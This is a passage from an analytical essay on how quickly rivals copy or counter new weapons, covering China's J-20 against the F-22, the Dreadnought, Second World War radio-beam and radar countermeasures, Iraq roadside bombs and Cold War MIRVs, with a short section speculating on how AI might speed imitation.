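China also had far more help than Germany had with the Dreadnought. Gilli and Gilli write that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of US stealth fighters. China acquired an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. It hired former employees of Western aerospace companies and bought engines and radars abroad to study. In The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets*, an American prosecutor says Su Bin admitted to an important role in a conspiracy to steal data on US military aircraft. Analysts still disagree about how much of the stolen material China used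 in the J-20.

All this help saved China little time. Work on the J-20 began in the late 1990s, so the aircraft took about twenty years to enter service, roughly as long as the F-22. China did not save much money either. A J-20 costs an estimated $100–120 million, 16 to 30 percent less than the estimated $143 million for an F-22.

The engines caused the most trouble. The J-20 was meant to have engines that would let it supercruise, or fly faster than sound without burning extra fuel in an afterburner. China spent about $22 billion on developing engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. In 2015 one exploded in a ground test, and in 2018 engineers reportedly still had not found the main cause of the problems. The J-20 went into service with older, weaker engines. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display had gone back to Russian engines.

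Gilli and Gilli concluded in 2019 that China had not closed the gap, and that nobody knew when its new engine would be ready. According to National Security Journal, J-20s built since 2023 have that engine, the WS-15, which lets them cruise at supersonic speed without afterburners. By its assessment, the gap with the American F-35 has narrowed significantly in some areas, though the F-35 is still harder to detect, especially from the front. Outsiders can't measure either aircraft's radar reflection, so such rankings are partly guesswork.

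Other signs of progress are easier to verify. China displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and in September 2025 it released footage of a naval version taking off from its newest aircraft carrier. By most outside estimates it now has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s. In December 2024 two tailless Chinese aircraft of a still newer type appeared over Chengdu and Shenyang. Three months later the United States chose a builder for its next fighter, the F-47. China may therefore start the next cycle roughly level with the United States, though much work remains between flying a prototype and fielding a fleet.

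China took about eighteen years to respond to the F-22, if the response is counted as a J-20 with the engine its designers wanted. Germany took less than six years to respond to the Dreadnought with a turbine-powered battleship of its own.

Even a perfect copy of the aircraft would not give China everything that made American stealth effective. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a US Air Force analysis by Ecklebe, who thinks Chinese experts give technology too much credit for American success and calls stealth "only part of the equation". An American officer has an obvious interest in believing this, but the bombers over Iraq in 1991 did depend on good planning, intelligence and electronic warfare as well as on their shape.

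### Has complexity made copying slower?

Gilli and Gilli use the Dreadnought and the J-20 to argue that imitation has become harder since the late nineteenth century because weapons have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, and *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 parts form about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to know which ones do.

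In their account, complexity has slowed copying in two ways. The first is that an imitator now needs a highly specialized industry to make use of a stolen design. In the First World War, car makers could switch to aircraft and tanks, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a good aircraft engine within a year of starting work on them. By the late Cold War, the Soviet Union had learned from spies how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but could not make them itself because its milling machines were not precise enough. It then bought better machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, which shows that a manufacturing barrier lasts only as long as nobody will sell the tools.

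The other is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that skilled people have it but can't fully write it down. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft easy to detect on radar. Shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 percent of their best productivity. Sometimes even the inventor loses the knowledge. The United States needed about ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material in some of its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost everyone who knew the process had left. Likewise, the US Air Force estimated in 2017 that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost about $10 billion.

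Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had offered a different explanation, adoption-capacity theory, which Brow uses. It holds that an innovation's spread depends on how much it costs and how far an organization has to change to use it. Gilli and Gilli quote him as writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and that closer ties with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to their article in *Correspondence* (2019), which includes a reply by Gilli and Gilli.

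China's experience supports each side on a different point. The engine was a specific technology, and China struggled with it for well over a decade despite having money and a strong motive, which counts against the view that hardware is the easy part. But if Ecklebe is right, China now has the hardware and has yet to learn to use it as the Americans do, as Horowitz's theory would predict. His idea of lootable technology also looks stronger today than it did in 2019 for weapons built mostly from commercial parts and software, such as small drones. SpektreWorks, for example, quickly copied an Iranian drone.

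Robert Farley, another political scientist, criticized the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), arguing that the Dreadnought was a new arrangement of existing technologies, while stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had the idea for a ship like the Dreadnought before Britain but built more slowly. Farley thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel because they also combine existing parts, and China seems to have mastered them more easily than stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that Farley had raised "very valid points", but they repeated their claim that the most advanced weapons have become harder to imitate over the past 150 years. If China copied guided weapons quickly, though, complexity delays the imitation of only some modern weapons.

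Farley also observed that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of every other country. In the second part of their reply in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli answered that being second may be of little use, because a stealth aircraft has to evade radar, and small defects let radar detect it. They also thought it remarkable that stealth had spread so slowly despite the published theory, the wreck in Serbia and the hacking.

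Germany also started from a stronger industrial position than China. In 1906 it already had some of the best steel and chemical companies in the world, whereas China in the late 1990s was a poor country whose experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli still regard China as the easier case, because its economy and military budget grew much faster and it had better access to foreign technology. But a rival with Germany's relative strength might have copied the F-22 much sooner, so some of the difference between six years and eighteen is probably due to the imitators rather than the weapons.

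The bombs don't fit a simple trend either. The atomic bomb was far more complex than a battleship, yet the Soviet Union copied it in four years because Stalin gave it priority over almost everything else. Gilli and Gilli seem right that copying the most advanced aircraft now takes a long time, and that stolen designs shorten it less than many people feared. They didn't claim that China would fail, and it hasn't. Their evidence gives much weaker support for a general law about modern weapons.

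China may not need to copy every weapon. The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* describes how, after watching the Gulf War, China invested in missiles that could keep American ships and aircraft at a distance instead of trying to match them one for one. A long adoption lag protects the leader less if the follower can counter the weapon without owning one.

### What AI could change

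Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that computers could not replace the judgement of experienced designers, and that AI could only complement human creativity. Their example was the F/A-18 fighter. Computer analysis failed to predict a problem with the aircraft and gave little help in solving it, so the contractor had to rely on extensive ground and flight tests. This part of their argument has dated, because AI has since helped to design Aires Tide, and language models have written guidance software that works in the easier simulated tests.

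An imitator could use AI agents to search fifty terabytes of data, far more than a design bureau can read, for the reason behind a puzzling design choice. AI might also help to write and check flight-control software, which was a problem for the J-20. The most valuable use might be diagnosing failures. If engineers have years of records from failed engine tests and still can't find the cause, a model trained on the published literature on metals, combustion and vibration could suggest explanations they had missed. France's hydrogen bomb shows how much one such suggestion can help.

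It is less clear what AI could do about knowledge that nobody has recorded. A model couldn't have learned how to make Fogbank from documents that didn't exist. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, found that later inventors build on military patents as readily as on civilian ones, but patents contain only what somebody managed to write down. AI can therefore most easily supply knowledge that already spreads well, such as the theory of stealth, which had been in print for decades before China had a stealth aircraft.

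But unwritten skill can sometimes be written down. Gilli and Gilli describe how nineteenth-century manufacturers turned part of what craftsmen knew into routines that semi-skilled workers could follow, and how Ford later let journalists publish every detail of its assembly line. Mass production then spread to other industries. Factories might now do something similar by using cameras and sensors to record how each part is made and whether it turns out well, then using a model to find the patterns. Lawrence Livermore's system for checking 3D-printed parts layer by layer is a small step in that direction. But a model can learn these patterns only after a great many parts have been made, including bad ones, and a country that is just starting has made very few.

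If a third of China's eighteen years went on design, software and working out why things failed, AI that made this work ten times faster would have cut the total to 12.6 years. That is still more than twice as long as Germany spent on its turbine battleship. If the share was two-thirds, the total would have been 7.2 years. Nobody has published a breakdown of the programme that would show which share is closer to the truth.

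AI could also make weapons harder to copy. Gilli and Gilli expect autonomy to add still more software and more ways for parts to interfere with one another. A rival that stole the software could run it immediately but would still have to adapt it to its own sensors, engines and airframe.

Fighter engines would be a good test because they depend on exact manufacturing and long experience. Turkey, South Korea and India are trying to develop their own, and they can use AI tools that China did not have in 2010. If one of these countries gets a reliable engine into service much faster than China did, without buying the technology from an established maker, that would be strong evidence that AI can replace some of the experience that imitators used to lack.

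## How quickly countermeasures appeared in past wars

Countering a weapon has often been much faster than copying it. Chinese engineers took about eighteen years to match the F-22. In September 1943, the German navy began using a torpedo that homed on the sound of propellers, and Allied escort ships were towing decoys before the end of the month. The size of the difference depends on which weapons we look at and when we judge that a countermeasure had begun to work.

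What the defender had to do also matters. Sometimes a change of tactics was enough, and sometimes engineers had to modify existing equipment or design and build a new system. Tactics would presumably change fastest and new systems take longest.

### Radio beams over Britain, 1940–41

Knickebein guided German bombers at night with two radio beams. The transmitter for the first beam sent Morse dots on one side of a narrow lane and dashes on the other, and the two merged into a steady note inside the lane. The pilot followed the lane and dropped the bombs where the second beam crossed it. Crews heard the signals on the receivers they already used for landing in bad weather, so nothing in the aircraft looked unusual.

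Jones spent the first half of 1940 collecting clues, two of which are described by HistoryNet. A captured airman had a scrap of paper giving a compass bearing for a "radio beacon", and an engineer who had examined a captured bomber told Jones that its landing receiver was much more sensitive than it needed to be. On 5 June, according to the NSA, the British intercepted a message mentioning Knickebein and the German town of Kleve. Jones briefed the cabinet on 21 June, and an aircraft found the beams the next day.

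Churchill then ordered the RAF to form a jamming unit. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), the historian Alfred Price writes that it was ready exactly two months later. Its first jammers were hospital machines for heating tissue with radio waves, which scientists had altered to transmit on the German frequencies. Large-scale night bombing began in August, so the jamming started within weeks. The Germans had made this easier by testing the beams over England in June and turning them off in July, which gave the British a warning and then time to prepare.

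HistoryNet says that Knickebein stopped working over Britain, but German airmen told Price that they could usually hear the beam through the jamming. They stopped using it because the jamming proved that the British knew where the beams were, and they were afraid of meeting night fighters there. The RAF had tried sending fighters along the beams a few times, without success. The jamming was effective on either account, but on Price's it worked mainly by making German crews afraid to use the beams.

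X-Gerät was more accurate and harder to jam. A bomber flew along one beam and crossed three others. A special clock used the time between crossings to work out the aircraft's speed and release the bombs automatically. Only Kampfgruppe 100 had the equipment. The unit was bombing British factories with it by August 1940, and later dropped incendiaries to mark targets for other crews.

British jammers called Bromide began operating in October. They made no difference on 14 November, when Kampfgruppe 100 led nearly 500 bombers to Coventry. The jammers transmitted a tone of 1,500 hertz, but the German receivers filtered out everything except 2,000 hertz. A German bomber had landed on an English beach on 6 November, and the tide flooded it while the army and navy argued over who had the right to capture it. The British discovered their mistake when they examined its receiver.

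British intelligence concluded that the corrected jammers worked, because no later raid was as concentrated as the one on Coventry. Price believed this too, until he went to a reunion of Kampfgruppe 100 and found that none of the radio operators he asked could remember any jamming. The officer who had set up the beams explained that the Germans had turned on false beams early, for the British to jam, and the real ones only a few minutes before the first bombers arrived. In the unit's raid reports, Price found just four occasions when jamming had been effective, the earliest in December 1940. He thinks Coventry suffered so badly because it had many timbered buildings and weak defences, and because the night was clear with a full moon.

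The response to X-Gerät took about two months if we count to the first jammer and four if we count to the first success. It would be fifteen months if we counted from the invasion of Poland, when some German bombers already carried the device.

The last of the German systems, Y-Gerät, used one beam. A ground station sent a signal to the bomber, which sent it back, and the delay gave the bomber's distance. An operator on the ground could then tell the crew when to release the bombs. The Luftwaffe first tried it in combat in mid-October 1940. Jones was well prepared, because an anonymous German had described the distance-measuring method in a report to the British embassy in Oslo in autumn 1939. The system also happened to use the same frequency as the BBC's television transmitter, which had been idle since the war began. The British used that transmitter to send back false signals, which disrupted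 the distance measurement.

By February 1941, four months after the first trial, Jones considered the contest "as good as won". HistoryNet calls this an exaggeration, since German pathfinders were still finding cities that spring. But in May, none of the Kampfgruppe 100 crews sent to Derby could pick up their beams.

### Window and the German night fighters

Window was the British name for strips of metallised foil that confused radar. The strips were about 30 centimetres long, roughly half the wavelength of the main German gun-aiming radar, so they reflected that radar's signal strongly. A bundle of 2,000 looked like a heavy bomber on the screen.

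The chiefs of staff authorised Window, a radar-jamming foil, in April 1942, but the RAF did not use it for another fifteen months. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that the Germans could imitate it and blind British radar, and Fighter Command wanted an airborne radar that could cope with it before the RAF used it. The Germans had similar foil and were also holding it back. Churchill overruled the last objections on 15 July 1943.

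On the night of 24 July, more than 700 bombers dropped Window on the way to Hamburg. Searchlights waved aimlessly, and ground controllers could not direct their fighters. The RAF lost twelve aircraft, or about 1.5 percent, compared with the 5 percent that had been typical. But on 17 August, twenty-four days later, it lost 40 of about 600 bombers in a raid on the rocket research station at Peenemünde.

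The quickest German answer was a change of tactics. Pilots of single-seat fighters gathered over the target and attacked bombers they could see against the searchlights and fires, instead of waiting for a controller to steer them by radar. Bright moonlight helped them at Peenemünde, so the bomber losses there may exaggerate how far the defence had recovered. The method also predated the use of Window on Hamburg, so the Germans did not devise it in those twenty-four days. Major Hajo Herrmann had been promoting it since April, and the air force had formed a unit for it in June.

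Changing the radars took longer. Engineers modified the ground sets to use the Doppler effect, which shifts the frequency of echoes from a fast-moving bomber much more than that of echoes from drifting foil. A new radar for night fighters, SN-2, used a longer wavelength that the existing strips did not reflect well. The first SN-2 sets reached squadrons in the autumn of 1943. Martin Streetly, writing for the Royal Air Force Historical Society, dates the general switch to SN-2 to June and July 1944, though other accounts put it some months earlier.

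The new radar also defeated a British device called Serrate, which let fighters home in on the old radar's signals. A British squadron using Serrate made 1,180 contacts between June and early September 1943, but only seven in July 1944. One of the squadrons that received a version of Serrate for the new radar first used it in January 1945.

The RAF countered SN-2 much faster, thanks to a stroke of luck. On 13 July 1944 a German crew mistakenly flew the opposite compass heading to the one they intended and landed in Suffolk. Their aircraft carried SN-2, and within about two weeks British bombers were dropping foil cut to the right length to jam it. The aircraft also carried Flensburg, a receiver that homed on Monica, the radar that warned British bombers of fighters behind them, so the RAF promptly removed Monica from its bombers.

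### Submarines, radar and the acoustic torpedo

German submarines had to spend much of their time on the surface to run their diesel engines and recharge their batteries, and they preferred to do this at night. The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1940* records that Britain fitted its first sea-search radars to fifteen aircraft in January 1940. For two years the radars were of little use after dark, because a submarine disappeared from the screen about a kilometre away, before the crew could see it. From June 1942 some aircraft carried a powerful searchlight, the Leigh Light, which the crew switched on for the last part of the approach.

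Within about three months, German submarines were carrying Metox, a receiver made in occupied Paris that picked up the radar's 1.5-metre waves. The Germans had captured one of the British radars and were flying it in one of their own aircraft that year, so they knew which wavelength to listen for.

A submarine's warning receiver can be crude and still work, because it can usually detect an aircraft's radar before the radar detects the submarine, provided the receiver covers the right wavelength. At a distance *r*, the strength of the radar signal reaching the submarine is proportional to 1/*r*². The echo must also travel back, so its strength at the aircraft is proportional to 1/*r*⁴. If the distance doubles, the signal at the submarine falls to a quarter of its strength, while the echo at the aircraft falls to a sixteenth.

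In March 1943, British aircraft began using a radar with a wavelength of about ten centimetres, which Metox could not detect. The Germans already had the radar's essential part, the cavity magnetron that generated the waves, from a British bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam in February. But their submarines did not get Naxos, a receiver for the new wavelength, until about September, and the early sets had a short range.

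Part of the delay came from a misdiagnosis. A British prisoner told interrogators that aircraft were homing on radiation from Metox. Tests showed that Metox did give off a faint signal, and in the summer the navy ordered its crews to stop using it. This plausible explanation distracted the navy from the real cause.

The Allies had much less trouble with the acoustic torpedo. German submarines first used the T5 in large numbers on 20 September 1943, against the escorts of two Atlantic convoys, and sank three escorts in that battle. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The Allies countered it with Foxer, a noisemaker that a ship towed a few hundred metres behind it. The torpedo circled the noisemaker until its battery ran out. By the end of September the US Navy had its own version on all its transatlantic escorts.

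Allied engineers could move this fast because the United States already had its own acoustic torpedo and understood how to fool one. The decoy was also very simple, since it only had to be louder than a propeller. Its serious drawback was that it drowned out the ship's sonar and made the submarine harder to find. German engineers designed a torpedo that would not chase Foxer, but they were still testing it when Germany surrendered, nearly twenty months after the decoy appeared.

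### Missiles over North Vietnam

On 24 July 1965 a Soviet-built S-75 missile shot down an American fighter over North Vietnam. The missile's crew tracked the aircraft with ground radar and steered the missile by radio. The Americans had known about the weapon since at least May 1960, when one shot down a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, but most US fighters still had nothing to warn the pilot that a missile radar was tracking them.

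Pilots immediately began flying low, where the radar had trouble tracking them, but this brought them within range of ordinary guns. Three days after the first loss, the US Air Force attacked missile sites from low altitude and lost six aircraft, mostly to gunfire. Pilots later learned that they could often dodge a missile with a sharp dive and turn if they saw it coming.

In August the Air Force began a project called Wild Weasel, which put radar receivers into two-seat F-100 fighters so that one man could fly while the other located the source of a signal. The crew would tempt missile operators into switching on their radar, follow the signal to the site and attack it. A Wild Weasel crew first destroyed a site on 22 December, five months after the first loss. The aircraft were already in service, and a small electronics company could supply the receivers quickly.

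The missiles remained dangerous, but North Vietnam had to fire many more of them to shoot down each aircraft. By the American count, it fired about 18 per aircraft shot down in 1965 and about 57 in 1967, by which time many US aircraft also carried jammers. The Soviet and North Vietnamese counts of aircraft shot down are much higher. The American count is probably somewhat too low, because the Air Force did not always record a damaged aircraft that crashed later as a combat loss.

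### Roadside bombs in Iraq

From the summer of 2003, insurgents in Iraq attacked American vehicles with bombs buried beside or under the road. They often set the bombs off by radio, using parts from mobile phones, car alarms or garage-door openers. The US Army already had a few jammers that could block such signals. Engineers had adapted them from Shortstop, a device for making enemy artillery shells explode too early. But the Army needed many thousands, and most of its vehicles in Iraq did not have one until about 2006 or 2007.

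By then many insurgents had switched to triggers that jammers did not affect, such as buried wires and pressure plates. Others used infrared sensors that reacted to engine heat. Some soldiers mounted a hot object on a pole in front of the vehicle to set off these bombs early, and the military introduced an official version, called Rhino, in 2006. Insurgents then aimed their bombs a few metres behind the sensor so that the blast still hit the vehicle, and soldiers began changing the length of the pole. None of these changes required more than a workshop.

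MRAPs, heavy trucks with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast from below, gave better protection however a bomb was triggered. They saved many lives, although the most powerful armour-piercing bombs could still get through. The Rhodesian and South African armies had already used such vehicles in the 1970s. US Marines in Iraq urgently asked for more than a thousand in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not send them in large numbers until late 2007.

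### Comparing the response times

The table groups the answers by type.

| Weapon | First use | Answer | Effective from | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed tactics** | | | | |
| Window | July 1943 | Fighters attacking by sight over the target | August 1943 | Over 3 weeks |
| **Modified equipment** | | | | |
| Knickebein | August 1940, in large raids | Altered hospital machines | August 1940 | Under 1 month |
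| Y-Gerät | October 1940 | BBC television transmitter | February 1941 | 4 months |
| S-75 missile over North Vietnam | July 1965 | Fighters with radar receivers | December 1965 | 5 months |
| Radio-controlled roadside bombs | Summer 2003 | Jammers adapted from Shortstop | 2006–07, for most vehicles | About 3 years |
| **New systems** | | | | |
| Acoustic torpedo | September 1943 | Towed noisemaker | September 1943 | Under 2 weeks |
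| 1.5-metre radar with searchlight | June 1942 | Metox receiver | Autumn 1942 | About 3 months |
| X-Gerät | August 1940 | Bromide jammer | December 1940 | 4 months |
| Ten-centimetre airborne radar | March 1943 | Naxos receiver | September 1943, at short range | About 6 months |
| Window | July 1943 | SN-2 radar | First half of 1944 | 6 to 12 months |
| Roadside bombs of all kinds | Summer 2003 | MRAP vehicles | Late 2007 | About 4 years |
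| **No wartime answer** | | | | |
| Proximity fuse | January 1943 | None by August 1945 | – | Over 2½ years |

The types of countermeasure differ less in speed than one might expect. New systems took anywhere from under two weeks, the fastest response in the table, to four years. The towed noisemaker was quick because it was simple and only a few hundred ships needed it. The MRAP was slow because the military needed thousands of large vehicles and took a long time to decide to buy them. The one change of tactics in the table was fast. Flying low over North Vietnam was an even faster response, but it made things worse.

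The table also mixes two standards, because the available evidence does. It uses the date of Wild Weasel's first success, but for the jammers in Iraq it uses the date when most vehicles had one. The response time in Iraq would be close to zero if we used the date of the first working jammer, and the response time to the S-75 would be well over a year if we used the date when most American strike aircraft had some protection against it.

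### What made an answer quick

Captured equipment helped in several cases. A German receiver recovered from a beach showed the British which tone to jam, and a German aircraft that landed in Suffolk let them counter the SN-2 night-fighter radar in two weeks, after months of knowing little about it. But the Germans had a captured magnetron before British aircraft began hunting submarines with magnetron radar, and they still took about half a year to supply a receiver that could detect it.

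Having scientists close to the fighting also helped. Jones worked with the officer who questioned captured airmen, and could telephone to ask for a second look at a captured bomber. A small team under the physicist Robert Cockburn built the first jammers by hand. A crude device can be the better choice when the enemy will make it obsolete in six months. Streetly told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that the British tended to rush crude equipment into production while it was still practically experimental, whereas the Germans built better sets but fielded too few of them.

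Spare factory capacity mattered more for the later stages. General Josef Kammhuber, who had commanded the German night fighters, said after the war that the British had introduced Window at exactly the right time. Weapons and Warfare reports that he thought German industry could probably have produced large numbers of resistant radars if Window had come earlier, but that by July 1943 it was too busy with other work, including the V-2 rocket. Kammhuber had a motive for blaming the factories, since the defences whose radars Window had jammed were largely his own. But the American experience with MRAPs supports his account, because the United States had plenty of industry and was still slow to produce the vehicles until officials made them a priority.

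Defenders probably saved the most time by already knowing the physical principle behind the weapon. Allied engineers already understood acoustic homing, and Jones had read about the principle of Y-Gerät a year before the Luftwaffe used it. None of the countermeasures in the table depended on a scientific discovery made after the weapon appeared. They are counter-inventions only in the modest sense that somebody had to think of the device and build it.

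If these cases are a guide, AI would have saved more time in noticing and diagnosing a weapon than in designing a countermeasure. Jones needed about six months to connect a few remarks and scraps of paper, and a system that could search every interrogation and technical report might have done it much sooner. Good signal analysis could have caught the mistake over the 1,500-hertz tone. It might also have stopped the RAF from retuning the radars of its bomber-support fighters in the late summer of 1944, in the mistaken belief that the Germans were jamming them. But no design tool would have shortened the fifteen months for which Britain held back Window, and AI would have done little to get armoured trucks built if the Pentagon had not ordered them.

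### Weapons that nobody countered

The cases in the table are famous partly because somebody found a clever countermeasure. Histories of countermeasures also contain much less about weapons that kept working. Eight of the eleven countermeasures in the table come from the Second World War. O'Dell writes in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that the night bombing campaign set off an arguably unprecedented race for technical supremacy, so it is a poor sample of wars in general.

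The Allies never found a way to stop a V-2 rocket in flight. When Germany began firing V-2s in September 1944, the RAF thought they might be controlled by radio and sent Fortress bombers with powerful jammers to interfere. Jack Furner, who had served in one of the jamming squadrons, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that the flights were pointless because there was no radio control to jam. The RAF lost some aircraft on these flights. Germany kept firing V-2s until March 1945, when the Allied advance was depriving it of launch sites.

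For the nine weapons in the table that were countered, the median time to the fastest effective countermeasure is four months. Including the V-2 and the proximity fuse, which nobody countered, does not change the median. But if historians have overlooked eight more uncountered weapons, more than half of the full list had no effective countermeasure during the war in which they appeared. Nobody has compiled a full list, so we can't say how far four months understates the usual time.

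Of the weapons considered here, the proximity fuse went longest without a countermeasure. It was a tiny radio set in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell. The set transmitted continuously and detonated the shell when the signal reflected from the target became strong enough. Gunners no longer needed a direct hit or an accurately timed explosion, which made shells perhaps five to ten times as lethal. An American cruiser first shot down an aircraft with a proximity-fused shell in January 1943.

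The Allies protected the secret of the proximity fuse by at first firing shells fitted with it only where duds would fall into the sea. They did not let their armies in Europe use the fuse against ground troops until December 1944. Neither Germany nor Japan fielded a jammer for it before surrendering.

Secrecy can't explain why jammers for proximity fuses were slow to appear afterwards. The RAF knew that a fuse triggered by a radio reflection could be deceived by radio. Jeff Jefford's history of the RAF's post-war jamming equipment, also in the Society's journal, lists a proximity-fuse jammer among the requirements for Britain's new jet bombers in about 1954. As far as Jefford could discover, it never entered service. The RAF was not losing bombers to proximity-fused shells at the time, so it had less reason to hurry than in 1940. The US Army did not field Shortstop, its own jammer for these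 shells, until the 1990s.

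## Countermeasures in peacetime: missile defence, multiple warheads and stealth

No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another's missile defences, so planners have had to guess how the two would perform against each other. In the 1960s, American planners spent billions of dollars on a weapon to defeat Soviet defences, most of which turned out not to exist. The weapon also made a surprise attack more tempting for both sides.

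### A mistake over Estonia

The Soviet Union was working on missile defence. In April 1960 an American spy plane photographed two large new radars at a test range in Kazakhstan. The US Air Force sped up its work on decoys in 1961. That year, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, presidential advisers doubted that American missiles could be relied on to get through after 1963.

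In July 1964 a satellite returned film of two unfamiliar launch sites, one of them near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia. Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain* uses declassified intelligence reports to reconstruct the argument that followed. Neither site had missiles or radars yet, so analysts couldn't tell whether the sites were meant to shoot down aircraft or nuclear warheads. In a joint estimate that December, the intelligence agencies said it was too early to judge. But the Pentagon had already decided in November to put several warheads on each of its new missiles and aim each warhead at a different target. These warheads are known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

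MIRVs defeat a missile defence by sending more warheads than it has interceptors. If Moscow has 100 interceptors and each can stop one warhead, an attacker who sends 150 warheads will get at least 50 through. This works however good the radar is, whereas a decoy works only if it fools the radar. Before 1964 many officers disliked MIRVs because they expected politicians to use them as an excuse to buy fewer missiles. After the Tallinn discovery they wanted the same number of missiles with more warheads.

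The one real missile defence, around Moscow, didn't require any of this. The Soviets planned 128 interceptors and built 64, at a time when the United States had more than 1,400 missiles on land and at sea. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that the Air Force also aimed more than 100 of its existing missiles at the defence sites. The Tallinn system was more worrying because it spread to more than 100 sites, each with 18 to 30 launchers, so even a slight ability to stop warheads would have mattered.

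In February 1966 a satellite photograph seemed to show a Soviet missile without wings, which suggested a weapon designed to fight above the atmosphere. In August 1967 the CIA concluded that a shadow had hidden the wings. It also noted that the sites had nowhere to store nuclear warheads, which interceptors of that period needed because they were too inaccurate to destroy a target without them. The missile was an anti-aircraft weapon, and Manteuffel suggests that its designers had in mind the B-70, a fast, high-flying bomber that the United States had long since cancelled and that never entered service. The United States was by then building a countermeasure to the Soviet missile.

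The CIA's finding did not stop the United States from developing MIRVs, which it first tested a year later, in August 1968. It deployed them on the land-based Minuteman III in 1970 and the submarine-launched Poseidon in 1971. Army and Air Force intelligence kept insisting that the Tallinn missiles might stop warheads, and dropped their last formal objection only in 1971.

### The treaty and the Soviet MIRVs

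In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each site. They cut this to one site per country in 1974. The Soviets kept theirs at Moscow, while the Americans ran one in North Dakota for a few months and then closed it.

The treaty removed the main official reason for MIRVs but did not restrict them. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry (Podvig 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*). By the mid-1970s the roughly 1,050 American land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads. A ban on MIRVs had been possible, since the United States could have checked a ban on flight tests without sending inspectors, as Arms Control Wonk (2016) points out. It concludes that the Nixon administration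 mainly wanted to keep its freedom of action.

The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them around 1975, about five years after the Americans. Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more, so the Soviet land-based force eventually had more warheads than the American one. Soviet MIRVs did more harm to the United States than a countermeasure could have done, because they were particularly good at destroying land-based missiles like the American ones.

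### Why several warheads per missile reward striking first

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to fire its whole force to destroy, on average, 70 of the enemy's missiles, leaving itself with none and the enemy with 30. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo and still keep a third of its force.

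| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 67 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Enemy missiles destroyed | 70 | 91 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 99 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 30 | 27 |

More generally, a missile with *m* warheads, each with a chance *p* of destroying a different silo, destroys *mp* enemy missiles on average. Striking first improves the balance of missiles whenever *mp* is greater than one. Here *mp* is 0.7 for a single warhead and 2.1 for three. Both governments can calculate this, so each also has to worry that the other is about to strike first. Missile defences make the problem worse, because a defence that could never stop a full attack might stop the 27 warheads the enemy had left after a first strike.

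In his December 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara estimated that if the Soviets put six warheads on some of their largest missiles and made their smaller ones more accurate, the number of Minuteman missiles surviving an attack would fall from 710 in 1970 to 90 in 1974. Such losses could tempt the Soviets to strike first, but US submarines at sea would also survive, which is the main reason a first strike was never a sensible choice for either side. The US government took this temptation seriously enough to return to one warhead per land-based missile after 2010, with the aim, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, of "reducing the incentives for either side to strike first".

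The Americans had seen this advantage from the start. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarizes the declassified parts of a 1976 history by Daniel Buchonnet of Lawrence Livermore. Buchonnet listed a better first-strike capability among the benefits planners expected. He thought MIRVs "probably contributed to an escalation of the arms race" because the Soviets would have noticed this benefit too.

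### Planning for the weapon that might come

McNamara's memorandum explains why the Pentagon didn't wait to find out what the Tallinn system was. It describes MIRVs as a hedge against a "higher-than-expected" threat. In McNamara's worst case, the Soviets would add 1,000 interceptors a year and have 7,200 by 1974, over a hundred times as many as they ever built at Moscow. He acknowledged this went beyond the intelligence estimates. But an earlier draft, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), assumed 5,000 interceptors by 1976 even in its ordinary projection. In 1968 McNamara's successor, Clifford, judged American forces "more than adequate" against the expected threat but still recommended a programme designed to meet a greater one (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson*).

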